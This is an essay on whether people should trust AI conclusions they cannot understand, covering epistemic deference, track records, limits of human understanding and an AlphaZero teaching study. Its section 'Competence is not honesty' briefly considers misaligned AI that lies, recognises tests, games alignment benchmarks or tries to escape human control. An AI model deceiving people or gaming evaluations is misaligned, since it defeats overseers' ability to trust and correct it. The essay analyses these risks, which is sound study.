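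Checking a formal proof is of little use unless someone understands what the formal statement means. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park 2026) gives a recent example. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. One team used an automated system to formalize the disproof in the proof checker Lean, but the system filled gaps with placeholders that the checker accepted even though they proved nothing. Another team completed the formalization, but only by assuming the two deepest results the disproof needed.

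Park's essay mainly argues that the United States should keep training mathematicians. He calls a proof a product and understanding a capacity, which a country can lose even if its libraries still hold the proofs. Researchers who studied a small neural network trained on modular arithmetic, the kind of addition we do on a clock face, found that it turned addition into rotation around a circle. They could see this only because they already knew the mathematics. Yet Park asks that AI systems that give important advice state their critical claims in a form that a program can check. He does not ask for better explanations, because fluent prose can persuade people of an invalid argument. His argument supports keeping people who can understand such claims, but it does not support withholding belief until those people have understood the proofs.

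### Could machines learn to explain?

Levent Doğan, whose question Gamburd quotes in his notes, asked why machines should stay unable to explain. A machine that can find a proof too hard for us might also be able to turn it into one we can follow. Gamburd's point about rewards does not rule this out, since developers could reward proofs for being legible as well as correct.

Explaining proofs to humans may be harder than finding them. *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility* (2026) predicts that automatic explanation will be a much bigger challenge than automatic formalisation. Turning a formal proof into English sentences is fairly easy, but the result is no more illuminating than the original. A real explanation has to fit the mathematical setting and the people who will read it.

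There are some hopeful signs that humans can follow AI proofs. In the experiments in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), AI systems tended to build proofs up from basic facts where a mathematician would cite an established result. This may partly explain why their proofs are long-winded, but the habit is partly predictable, so readers can learn to expect it. On the day OpenAI announced the Erdős disproof, nine mathematicians published a paper that verified the argument and explained it for human readers. They had to simplify and improve the argument first, so the explanation was partly human work.

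If machines become good at explaining, much of the conflict disappears, since people could ask for an explanation along with each result. But they can only pass on reasons that a human can take in. If every proof of some theorem is too long for anyone to follow, even a machine that explains well can't give people a proof they can follow.

### Whether explanation is necessary or only valuable

The weak version of the view is that explanation is valuable, and hardly anyone denies it. On Science Friday's *Could AI Make Mathematicians Obsolete?*, the mathematician Emily Riehl said that an oracle that only sorted theorems into true and false would leave mathematicians unsatisfied. They would look for proofs that explained the results, as they already do when a human proof explains too little. But people who look for the reason a theorem is true have already accepted that it is true, so the weak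 version presupposes that an unexplained proof can give us knowledge.

The strong version says that there is no knowledge without an explanation. Writers who seem to hold it often mean something milder. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) hold that a proof has epistemic value only if it adds to mathematicians' understanding, but they caution against taking "epistemic value" to mean mainly justification. Their view therefore allows that a proof could justify belief in its conclusion but have little other value.

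Nguyen, a critic of the demand, holds that truth is worth having whether or not we grasp it. An engineer who relies on a theorem to show that a bridge will stand benefits from it even if nobody knows why the theorem is true. Someone who holds the strong version of the demand can agree that such truths are useful and still deny that we know them. But they must then explain what is missing other than reliability, since a person who honestly ran fifteen rounds of the prime test may be more likely to be right than someone who has read thousands of pages of proof.

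Schwartz, the physicist who doubted that AI must be interpretable, criticized the idea that a machine which understands something should be able to pass it on to us. He likened it to a saying often attributed to Ernest Rutherford, that you do not understand a concept unless you can explain it to a child. He replied that a child and a Nobel laureate have much the same mental capacity on an evolutionary scale, whereas a machine may be as far from us as we are from a cat, and nobody expects to teach a cat calculus. He also thought that physicists prize symmetry because it makes the laws easier for them to understand, although electromagnetic fields behave the same way whether or not anyone knows about relativity.

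Schwartz was writing about machines whose predictions people can test. A physicist can use a network that identifies top quarks without knowing how it does so, because she can measure how often it is right. His argument does not justify believing a machine about claims that nobody can test, where the demand for reasons is most pressing.

Critics also argue that the demand would disqualify most of what people know. Hardwig, for example, believed that smoking causes lung cancer but had no evidence of his own. Easwaran conceded that nobody could live by the norm outside mathematics, since we have to believe road signs and friends who say they will meet us for dinner. Even scientists rely on an author's word that an experiment took place, and ask only that others be able to repeat it.

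Gamburd replies that ordinary trust among mathematicians is like holding a promissory note. A mathematician who cites a theorem she has not checked could redeem the note by asking for the proof and, with the right training, following it. This would be impossible with a proof that no human can read.

The reply works better for mathematicians than for everyone else. Hardwig, who could not master calculus, would probably never follow the proof of a theorem about fluids. The proof is still useful to him because experts can try to follow it, would probably discover any mistake, and will complain if they can't follow it. People can also discover mistakes by repeating an experiment, running a checker or comparing predictions with what happens. A conclusion that passes such tests can deserve his belief even if no human understands the reasons for it. If no one can test the conclusion, and the machine's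 record covers only easier questions, a reason that humans can judge may be the only way to tell it from a mistake.

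## The view that humans should defer to a better reasoner

Most patients take a doctor's advice without studying medicine, because the doctor is more likely to be right than they are. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom applied the same reasoning to machines. He argued that a superintelligence would be better placed than we are to find things out, so its beliefs would probably be more accurate than ours on most topics. He concluded that we should "defer to the superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible", and called this the principle of epistemic deference. If he is right, a conclusion can deserve belief because a more reliable mind reached it, even if no human can follow or check the reasons for it.

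Bostrom was discussing which goals people should give a superintelligence, and he suggested leaving part of the choice to the machine because we may be confused about what we want or what is right. His argument applies far beyond the choice of goals, though he hedged it with "probably" and "on most topics", and EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* describes it as a heuristic. The argument doesn't settle what you should do with your own reasons when a superintelligence contradicts you. Philosophers have long debated the same problem for people who disagree with human experts.

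### Zagzebski's preemption thesis

In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) defends the preemption thesis, which holds that an authority's belief gives you a reason to believe the same thing, and that this reason replaces your other reasons rather than adding to them. Suppose you think it is 18 degrees outside and an accurate thermometer reads 12. On this view, you should believe it is 12, not compromise on 13, because your guess no longer counts. In *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's book on the subject, Baril notes that Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS devices as authorities, so on her account a machine could be one.

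Zagzebski thinks you may treat someone as an authority if you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out yourself. She modelled this on Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, and took from him the argument that if you follow a better judge only some of the time, you will be right less often than if you always follow them.

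Suppose an adviser answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time, you answer them correctly 70% of the time, and your mistakes are independent of each other. Whenever you disagree, exactly one of you is right. The chance that it is the adviser is:

P(adviser right | you disagree) = (0.95 × 0.30) / (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70) = 0.285 / 0.320 ≈ 0.89

If you would get 700 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right, an adviser would get 950 right, and your errors were independent of hers, you would disagree on about 320 questions. She would be right on 285 of those. Always following her would give you 950 right answers. If you kept your own answer in a random quarter of the disagreements, you would lose about 71 right answers and gain about 9, so your total would fall to about 888. You could do better than the adviser only if you could pick out the disagreements in which you were right, but then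 you would be the better judge of those questions and she would not be your authority on them.

In this example, your own opinion should still affect how confident you are in the adviser's answer, even though it never changes which answer you should choose. When the two of you agree, she is right in 665 cases out of 680, or 98%, compared with 89% when you disagree. Strict preemption would ignore this information. Its defenders can reply that an expert has usually considered the evidence you have, so adding your opinion to hers counts that evidence twice. That is often true of a doctor and a patient, but it depends on the adviser knowing what you know.

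Keren (2014), in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, accepts preemption but rejects Zagzebski's defence of it. Raz's example was a choice between selling shares and not selling them, but a believer can also suspend judgement. If you suspended judgement in all 320 disagreements, you would have 665 true beliefs and 15 false ones, instead of the 950 and 50 you would have by deferring. You would avoid 35 mistakes but miss 285 truths, which is worthwhile only if a false belief is more than eight times as bad as a true one is good. Zagzebski answered that an authority can suspend judgement too, and that you should do so when she does. But she allowed that someone who hates error more than he loves truth might reasonably suspend judgement more often. Doing so could make sense for a decision that nobody can reverse.

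Other critics object that accuracy isn't all we want. Popowicz (2019), in *Epistemic Authority, Autonomy, and Humility*, describes the dispute as a conflict between having true beliefs and having beliefs that reflect all our reasons, and says Zagzebski gives priority to truth. Popowicz argues that we also go to authorities for guidance and for help with our own inquiries. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Jäger calls preemption a "Hobbesian approach" and thinks a good authority helps us understand. These are real benefits, but a superintelligence could not help us understand a conclusion that was beyond us, and we would still have to decide whether to believe it.

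### When an authority's verdict seems absurd

Suppose a doctor you trust tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of your life. Zagzebski answered that you can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Jennifer Lackey later objected that if the doctor's word has replaced all your own reasons, you have none left for rejecting the advice.

In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defends preemption but doesn't think Zagzebski's answer works. If the doctor's word has cancelled your medical reasons, you can't use them to show that she is no authority. He compares the patient to a man who sees objects that look red and then learns that a red light is shining on them. However vivid the red looks, it is no longer evidence of their colour. On his view, you can reject the doctor's advice only on grounds that don't depend on your own medical judgement, such as the disagreement of other doctors.

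He also warns against rejecting a verdict just because it seems absurd, since some verdicts that seem absurd are true. For example, if you add 12 metres to a rope that fits tightly around the equator and raise it to an even height all the way round, the gap beneath it will be about 1.9 metres, though most people expect it to be close to zero. The circumference of a circle is 2π times its radius, so adding 12 metres to the circumference adds 12 divided by 2π, or about 1.9 metres, to the radius.

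The patient who refuses the 4,000 pills still seems reasonable, for a simpler reason than either philosopher gives. Even excellent doctors occasionally misspeak, and 4,000 pills an hour is almost never the right dose, so it is much more likely that the doctor misspoke. This reasoning would be harder to apply to a superintelligence, because we should expect some of its true conclusions to sound absurd to us. Grundmann's remedy would require a second superintelligence, different enough from the first not to share its mistakes.

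### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

Some philosophers doubt that a machine can be an epistemic authority in the full sense. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, explains that on one family of views, an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate its reasons. The philosopher Rico Hauswald holds instead that an authority need only be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge. On his account, some AI systems may already be what he calls artificial epistemic authorities, whether or not they have beliefs. Hauswald's definition seems more useful for deciding what to believe, since we already rely on instruments such as thermometers without asking whether they have beliefs.

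Juan Durán and Nico Formanek made a similar argument about computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). Their view, computational reliabilism, is that we can be justified in believing a simulation's results, even if nobody can follow the simulation, when they come from a process that usually gives correct results. They describe four kinds of evidence that a process is reliable: tests of whether the program does what its makers intended and whether its results match the world, checks on whether the results survive small changes to the model, the past success of similar methods, and expert knowledge of the subject. A weather model can have strong evidence of all four kinds, since forecasters find out each day whether it was right. Much of this evidence is unavailable if nobody can ever compare the results with anything.

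### What a track record proves

Suppose people check n of a machine's answers, chosen at random from questions of a certain kind, and find no mistakes. If the machine's true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately:

p ≈ 3/n

If a machine answers 300 questions correctly in a row, you can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%, because a machine that made mistakes 1% of the time would get all 300 right only about one time in twenty. If even one error in 10,000 would be too many, you would need to check about 30,000 answers and find no mistakes to have the same confidence.

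This limit applies only to questions drawn in the same way as the ones people checked. A perfect score on 300 questions about arithmetic puts no limit on the error rate for questions about economics, and it means little if the machine's sellers chose which 300 to publish. The consequences for deference can be large. If the adviser who was right 95% of the time is right only 60% of the time on some untested kind of question, while you are still right 70% of the time, the calculation becomes:

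P(adviser right | you disagree) = (0.60 × 0.30) / (0.60 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.70) = 0.18 / 0.46 ≈ 0.39

You should now trust your own judgment when you disagree with the adviser. She may sound just as sure as before, so you may not be able to tell from her answers that anything has changed.

Forecasting is a good test of deference because people can't check a forecast when it is made but can check it later. On the website Metaculus, people and AI systems forecast the same events, and their scores depend on what happens. You can therefore find out whether a machine forecasts better than you do, even if you know nothing about how it makes its forecasts.

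Good scoring rules also reward forecasters for saying what they think. One common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely, and says so, expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, which is 0.21. If she exaggerates and says 90%, she expects 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81, which is 0.25. She therefore has no reason to exaggerate if she cares only about her score.

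A good forecasting record is a strong reason to trust a machine's next forecast of a similar kind. But forecasting contests need questions with clear answers that arrive fairly soon. Success in them is weaker evidence that the machine can predict what will happen in a hundred years. It is weaker still as evidence that the machine can judge whether a war would have broken out if a government had acted differently, since no one can ever observe that outcome.

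### Lange's case against preemption by machines

Lange considers preemption, the view that an AI system's answer should replace the user's own reasons, and argues that the usual objections to it are stronger when the authority is a machine. Users who are impressed by a system's record may wrongly assume that it has already taken account of everything they know. AI systems can also shape what people read and believe, which makes it harder for people to notice that they are trusting a bad source. A doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained diagnosis may be left with no medical reasons at all.

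Lange adds that human experts show when they may be wrong by hesitating or expressing doubt, and that machines don't. This is less true of language models, whose answers often include expressions of doubt and written reasoning. But these signs are unreliable, because a wrong answer can be worded confidently, and the written reasoning may not be what led to the answer.

Lange prefers a total-evidence view, on which you weigh the machine's answer along with your other reasons. You should normally defer to a system that has proved reliable, but withhold or reconsider your deference in four situations:

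- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same mistakes.
- A comparably reliable human or machine disagrees.
- You have reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

In practice, this is closer to preemption than it sounds. Grundmann also makes exceptions when you have reason to think that you hold evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on matters outside her field, or that the evidence allows more than one reasonable answer. Both philosophers would have you follow the authority by default and watch for exceptions. They differ more on what you should do the rest of the time. Lange wants doctors and engineers to keep using their own judgement so that they don't lose the skill they need to spot an exception.

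Lange thinks few current AI systems meet his standard. Some medical imaging systems come close, because they do one well-defined job, have been through rigorous clinical trials and leave clinicians free to question an odd result. A superintelligence would have trouble meeting his first condition whenever people had no way to validate its answer. His view therefore does not give us general permission to defer to it, however well it has done on other questions.

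A related compromise, which its proponents call epistemic heed, applies even to a superintelligence that makes no mistakes. On this view, people should reason for themselves as far as they can, then consider the machine's opinion carefully and try to work out why it differs from their own. Proponents argue that practical wisdom comes from practice, so people who always defer will lose an ability that is part of living well. One objection is that heeding a correct answer doesn't make it any more correct. Defenders reply that efficiency isn't all that matters, since people still walk to places they could reach faster by car.

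This is sensible advice for staying competent, but it helps less when you have compared the two answers and tried and failed to understand the machine's reasons. Defenders of this approach say that you should then tend to take the machine's advice if it is clearly superior, which is roughly what Bostrom originally recommended.

### Competence is not honesty

So far we have assumed that the adviser might make mistakes but would not lie. Baril explains that Zagzebski also requires us to trust a speaker's sincerity before we believe what the speaker tells us. Zagzebski argues that I naturally say what I think is true unless I have some special reason not to, and that other people are basically like me, so I have some reason to think they do the same. It is doubtful that this argument extends to a superintelligence, which might be very unlike us. Unlike a thermometer, a superintelligence could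 lie, and it might have a motive to if it had aims of its own.

Greater competence does not make up for dishonesty. Suppose a machine knows the answer to a share c of yes-or-no questions, and says what it believes on a share h of them, independently of whether it is right. Then the share of its answers that are true is:

ch + (1 − c)(1 − h)

The second part covers the cases in which the machine tries to deceive you but is mistaken, and so tells you the truth by accident. If it knows the answer 99% of the time but is honest only 60% of the time, about 60% of what it says is true. In the earlier example, you did better to trust yourself at that level of reliability. If the machine is honest less than half the time, it becomes a worse guide as it becomes more competent, because fewer of its lies turn out to be true.

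People do not yet have a good way to establish that a machine is honest. A misaligned machine, meaning one whose aims conflict with what its developers intended, might mislead people to achieve those aims. In its *Risk Report* (2026), the AI company Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that had gone undetected. It listed as a limitation of this argument that the models might recognize tests more often than the company believed.

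The evaluation organisation METR reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and had less confidence in the safeguards and the training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

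Their main reason for reassurance was a limit on the models' abilities that a superintelligence would not have. Even for the July models, that reason may not have held for much longer. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again rated the catastrophic risks as low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

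A failure to rule out misalignment means that anyone who defers to a more capable successor would need better evidence of honesty than Anthropic could offer in 2026, though the failure is not evidence that a model is lying. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that researchers have no agreed way to measure the risk that more capable AI systems will try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but she finds it hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them.

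### From questions we can check to questions we can't

An honest machine could still be unreliable on questions that nobody can check. We would have to infer from a machine's performance whether it is a superintelligence, and we can score that performance only on questions whose answers we can eventually recognise. This problem remains even if, as a defender of Bostrom's principle might argue, a superintelligence can't be unreliable on questions we can't check because it far exceeds us in almost every domain by definition.

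Testers can strengthen the inference by asking questions that are very hard to check and then spending months checking a random sample of the answers. They can also ask about experiments that no one has done yet and then do them. If a machine's accuracy stays at 99% as the questions get harder, that is some reason to think it will stay high on questions a little harder than those in the test. If it falls steadily from 99% to 80%, people should expect it to keep falling. Both predictions extend a trend beyond the test, and the 3/n limit applies only to the kinds of question that testers sampled.

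Developers can reward a machine for being right only if they can tell when it is right. On other questions, they may end up rewarding answers that human judges find convincing, whether or not those answers are right. A machine trained in both ways could be excellent at mathematics and forecasting but much less reliable on questions whose answers developers can't check, even if it had no intention to deceive.

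Our own judgement may also get worse on such questions, which strengthens the case for deference. When the adviser's accuracy fell to 60% in the earlier example, you did better to trust yourself because yours was still 70%. If yours had fallen to 50%, no better than chance, the adviser would be right in 60% of your disagreements and you should prefer her answer. But you would have little reason to feel sure of her answer, and on a question that nobody had tested, you wouldn't know that the figure was 60%.

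## Whether any conclusion lies beyond human understanding

Someone who defers to a machine today can hope that people will understand its reasons later. If some conclusions are beyond every human mind, then in some cases people never will. The physicist David Deutsch thinks humans can understand anything that has an explanation, while the linguist Noam Chomsky thinks it is obvious that some explanations are beyond human understanding.

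### Deutsch's argument for universality

The astronomer Martin Rees suggested that parts of reality may be beyond the capacity of our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. David Deutsch replied in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), in a passage that the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes at length. He argued that if our brains lack only speed and memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If we lack something that no such aid could supply, then Rees was claiming that the world is not explicable. Deutsch thought this amounted to an "appeal to the supernatural", no more justified than the Greek myth that winter comes because the goddess Persephone spends part of each year in the underworld.

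Deutsch calls a mind that can understand anything that can be explained a universal explainer. He thinks humans are universal explainers, and guesses that any true AI would be one too. If he is right, a superintelligence could be faster than we are and remember more, but it could not have ideas that we could not understand, so what Bostrom calls quality superintelligence could not exist.

The argument from computation has four steps, which are not equally secure.

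1. A single machine can carry out any computation that any digital computer can, given enough time and memory. Alan Turing proved this in 1936 for idealised computers.
2. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper and time can do the same. This follows from Turing's proof, because each step only requires the person to read a symbol, look up a rule and write a symbol.
3. A universal computer can simulate every physical process, including whatever happens in a brain. Nobody has proved this. Michael Nielsen's essay *Interesting problems* calls it the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle and says it raises a problem that few scientists have worked on. The argument can do without it if the superintelligence runs on an ordinary computer.
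4. Anyone who can carry out a piece of reasoning can come to understand it, given enough time and help. This is a conjecture, and it is what most of the dispute is about.

One of Deutsch's defenders on LessWrong objected that Deutsch does not treat explaining as just another computation. Deutsch has a separate reason for thinking that our ability to explain has no limit: universality tends to arrive in a jump. Roman numerals run out of symbols as numbers get larger, but ten digits and a rule about their position are enough to write any whole number. Deutsch thinks that human thought made a similar jump.

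The example also shows that a system can be universal in one respect and limited in another. With the same ten digits, people cannot write one third exactly as a decimal that ends. Deutsch could reply that people got round this by inventing fractions, and that his claim is about their ability to invent. But even if people have overcome every limit they noticed, it doesn't follow that they would notice every limit.

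### Following the steps without understanding them

Another participant in the LessWrong discussion considered what he could have done in kindergarten. He knew some arithmetic and could have learned the rules of Boolean logic, which combine true and false values and are enough to build any computation. In that sense, he could have performed every operation a computer can. But he would not have known why he was doing any of it, and if he had forgotten part of it, he could not have worked it out again. A patient child could likewise confirm that each line of a formal proof obeys the rules without learning anything about the theorem.

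This is a good objection to treating computation as understanding. But it doesn't show that the child can never understand the proof, because the child might study mathematics and understand it twenty years later. Deutsch's defenders can say that we stand to a superintelligence as a child stands to an adult. Their opponents think we are more like Rees's chimpanzee, which would not understand quantum theory however long it lived.

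The man who imagined himself in kindergarten accepted that he might come to understand anything if someone gradually added better hardware to his brain, but he doubted that this later self could explain everything to his present one. Deutsch's claim is much easier to defend if "humans" includes people with greatly enlarged brains, but it then doesn't help people with ordinary brains decide whether to believe a machine.

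### McGinn and Chomsky on the limits of minds

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn called a type of mind cognitively closed to any property or theory that its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and humans can grasp things that monkeys can't, such as what an electron is. Human minds also evolved, and McGinn saw no reason to expect that they could grasp everything.

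McGinn's view avoids Deutsch's charge of supernaturalism. Monkeys can't conceive of electrons, but electrons aren't supernatural. Similarly, something could be beyond our understanding and still have a natural explanation that another mind could grasp. Deutsch treats "humans could never explain it" as if it meant "it has no explanation", but the second follows from the first only if humans are universal explainers, which is what he is trying to show. He is right that we should not explain winter by appealing to a realm we can't understand, but McGinn uses cognitive closure to explain why some events still baffle us, not to explain the events themselves.

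McGinn imagined a mind whose ideas were all copies of things it had sensed. It could watch salt dissolve and wonder why, but it could never understand the reason, because it could not form the idea of an atom. He thought we are in the same position when we ask how the brain produces consciousness. In his view, some natural property of the brain must be responsible, but when we look inward we find only our conscious states, not what links them to the brain.

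McGinn also argued that a full theory of how brains produce experience would tell us what echolocation is like for a bat. He suggested that we can't have such a theory because we can't form a concept of the bat's experience. One possible answer is that a theory could explain human experience without covering bats. McGinn admitted that our long failure to solve the problem was "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive".

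Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they are not. Chomsky (2014) argues in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* that anyone who accepts modern biology should regard the existence of mysteries as a truism, and he cites Deutsch's book as an example of denying this. The genes that allow us to grow arms and legs also prevent us from growing wings, and he expects minds to have limits for the same reason. Rats never learn to run a maze based on prime numbers, however much they are trained, because they can't form the concept of a prime.

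The comparison with bodies proves less than Chomsky suggests. A computer's circuits are fixed when it leaves the factory, yet it can run programs that nobody had thought of at the time. A fixed human nature might likewise allow an unlimited range of ideas. Chomsky also mentions ants and bees, which navigate in ways that we can't without instruments, but biologists can explain how a bee finds its way home. The rats are a better example, since they lack the concept as well as the skill.

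McGinn and Chomsky read the history of physics differently. Locke thought a true science of matter would always be beyond us. McGinn says Locke now looks wrong, while Chomsky thinks he had a point. In Newton's theory, bodies attract one another across empty space, which Newton himself considered absurd. According to Chomsky, scientists never made this conceivable, and instead lowered their aim from understanding the world to understanding theories about it. But Einstein's theory of gravity later removed the instant pull across empty space that had troubled Newton. Mass curves space and time around it, and changes in the curvature spread no faster than light. Physicists can explain this and use its ideas elsewhere, though it isn't the kind of mechanism, like the gears of a clock, that Newton's contemporaries wanted. Whether physicists understand gravity therefore depends partly on how much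 we expect from an explanation.

We can tell that rats can't understand prime numbers because we understand them ourselves, but we can't examine our own case this way. One LessWrong participant observed that we can't think of what we can't think of, and can only notice that we are confused. This makes it hard to prove that a particular question is beyond our understanding. It also weakens Deutsch's case, because a long list of things people have explained gives little evidence about things they could never conceive of.

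### Yampolskiy's impossibility claims

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks he can show that human understanding of advanced AI has limits. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he claims that some of an advanced AI's decisions have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. He also claims that, for some decisions, no human could completely understand any accurate explanation.

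Suppose a bank uses a neural network that weighs a hundred facts about a mortgage applicant. She will learn almost nothing if the bank gives her all hundred facts and every weight in the network. She will understand an explanation that gives only the two most important facts, but it will be inaccurate because the other 98 also affected the decision.

Yampolskiy's more general argument is about compression. There are 2^N strings of N binary digits, and the number of shorter strings, counting the empty one, is:

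1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(N−1) = 2^N − 1

Strings of length N outnumber all shorter strings combined, so not every one can have its own abbreviation. Yampolskiy infers that the shortest explanation of some decisions is a full account of everything that went into them.

The counting correctly shows that some strings can't be shortened, but it doesn't show that a machine's decision about a mortgage is one of them. The argument also assumes that an explanation must preserve everything that affected the decision. Yet Yampolskiy himself says that an ideal explanation is a proof that the decision was correct. His example is a chess engine that explains a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve moves. That explanation is completely accurate, even though it leaves out almost everything that happened inside the engine. To decide whether to believe a conclusion, you usually need to know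 why it is true, not everything that led the machine to it.

Two of Yampolskiy's other arguments are weaker. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system able to express basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and from this he concludes that some decisions can't be explained. But a machine using the same system couldn't prove those statements either, so the theorem doesn't show a difference between its mind and ours. Yampolskiy also predicts that humans could not grasp any concept that required an IQ above 250, since nobody has scored that high. An IQ score compares a person with other people, so it is unclear what it would mean for a concept to require a score that nobody has.

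Yampolskiy concedes that, given infinite time, people belong to the same theoretical class of computers as superintelligent machines. The limit he describes is therefore practical, but practical limits can be severe. A year has about 31.56 million seconds, so a person who followed a trillion steps at one a second, without sleeping, would need:

1,000,000,000,000 / 31,560,000 ≈ 31,700 years

At one step a second, a person would need about 32,000 years to check an argument of a trillion steps, which is about six times as long as people have had writing. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would finish in 17 minutes. A million people could divide the steps among themselves and finish in less than twelve days, but none of them would have followed the whole argument. Humans could follow it "in principle", but that doesn't help anyone who wants to understand it.

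People rarely understand a long calculation by going through every step, though. To add the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000, you could do 999,999 additions, or you could notice that the first and last numbers add up to 1,000,001, as do the second and the second to last, and so on through 500,000 pairs. Multiplying 500,000 by 1,000,001 gives the total, 500,000,500,000, and the pairing explains why it is correct. Deutsch's view is much more plausible if a machine's trillion steps usually have a shortcut of this kind, which people could find or the machine could teach them.

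### Whether closed ideas are coherent

Some truths may have no explanation shorter than a check of every case. Programs have worked backwards from checkmate to determine the correct result of every chess position with seven or fewer pieces. Some of the wins take hundreds of moves, and even experts can't see the point of many of those moves. Perhaps the only reason a particular move wins is that all the others fail. A superintelligence could remember more of the alternatives than we can, but there might be nothing more for it to understand. Facts like these don't contradict Deutsch's view, since no other mind has an explanation of them that we lack.

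The idea of creative achievements that no human mind could understand may not be coherent. Perhaps everything we fail to understand is either something we could learn or something that only an exhaustive search could settle. For cognitive closure to exist, there must also be things with fairly short explanations that use concepts no human could form.

The idea that some conclusions lie beyond human understanding seems coherent, because we can describe some of the evidence that would support it. Suppose a machine composed music that sounded like static to everyone, but other machines, built independently, could predict the second half from the first. We would have good reason to think the music had a pattern, even if nobody could hear it. But people might learn to recognise the pattern after years of practice, so we would not yet know that it was beyond human understanding. If every known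 method of teaching failed, the evidence that it was would be stronger, though a better teacher might still succeed.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Researchers have tried to teach people a machine's chess ideas. AlphaZero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2017, became far stronger than any human by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) found that the program's network contained many human chess concepts, even though it had never trained on human games.

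Some parts of such networks match our concepts less well. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) studied another network, which plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which are responsible for its superior play. This suggests that the network relies partly on concepts that aren't ours, but it doesn't suggest that we couldn't learn them.

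Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether people could learn concepts from AlphaZero. They searched its network for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it chose from weaker lines it had considered, and treated each pattern as a candidate concept. They kept a candidate only if example positions helped an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero find the right moves in new positions, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because these did not fit AlphaZero's games consistently better than human games. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both stages.

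Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, with four puzzles per concept. Next, they studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, without any description of the concepts. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's.

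| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they solved 25% of the puzzles before studying AlphaZero's play and 47% afterwards. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to make a threat that provoked Black into advancing a pawn, then moved the bishop to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but not about combining them in this way. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before and two of four afterwards.

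The evidence is encouraging but thin. The grandmasters improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call the average gain statistically significant. As a cruder test, if each of the ten changes had been equally likely to be an improvement or a decline, eight or more would have been improvements about 5% of the time. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other positions. The paper acknowledges that the participants may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, or that the second set of puzzles may have been easier.

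The experiment suggests that people can learn some of what a superhuman machine knows, even when nobody can put it into words. It doesn't show how much they can learn, because the researchers selected concepts that another machine could learn. The discarded 97.6% of concepts were not necessarily beyond human understanding, since many may have been useless, already familiar or relevant to only one position. McGinn can accept the grandmasters' success, because he never claimed that every machine concept is beyond us. Deutsch can attribute their failures to the short time they had to study, or to their having no chance to try other moves against AlphaZero and see its replies.

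Chess players have learned from machines without catching up with them. Carter reports that players study engines' lines extensively and that today's top grandmasters are stronger than any previous generation, though many engine moves still baffle them. In a 2005 tournament, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters and supercomputers. By the time of AlphaZero, according to Carter, a human partner no longer improved a machine's play.

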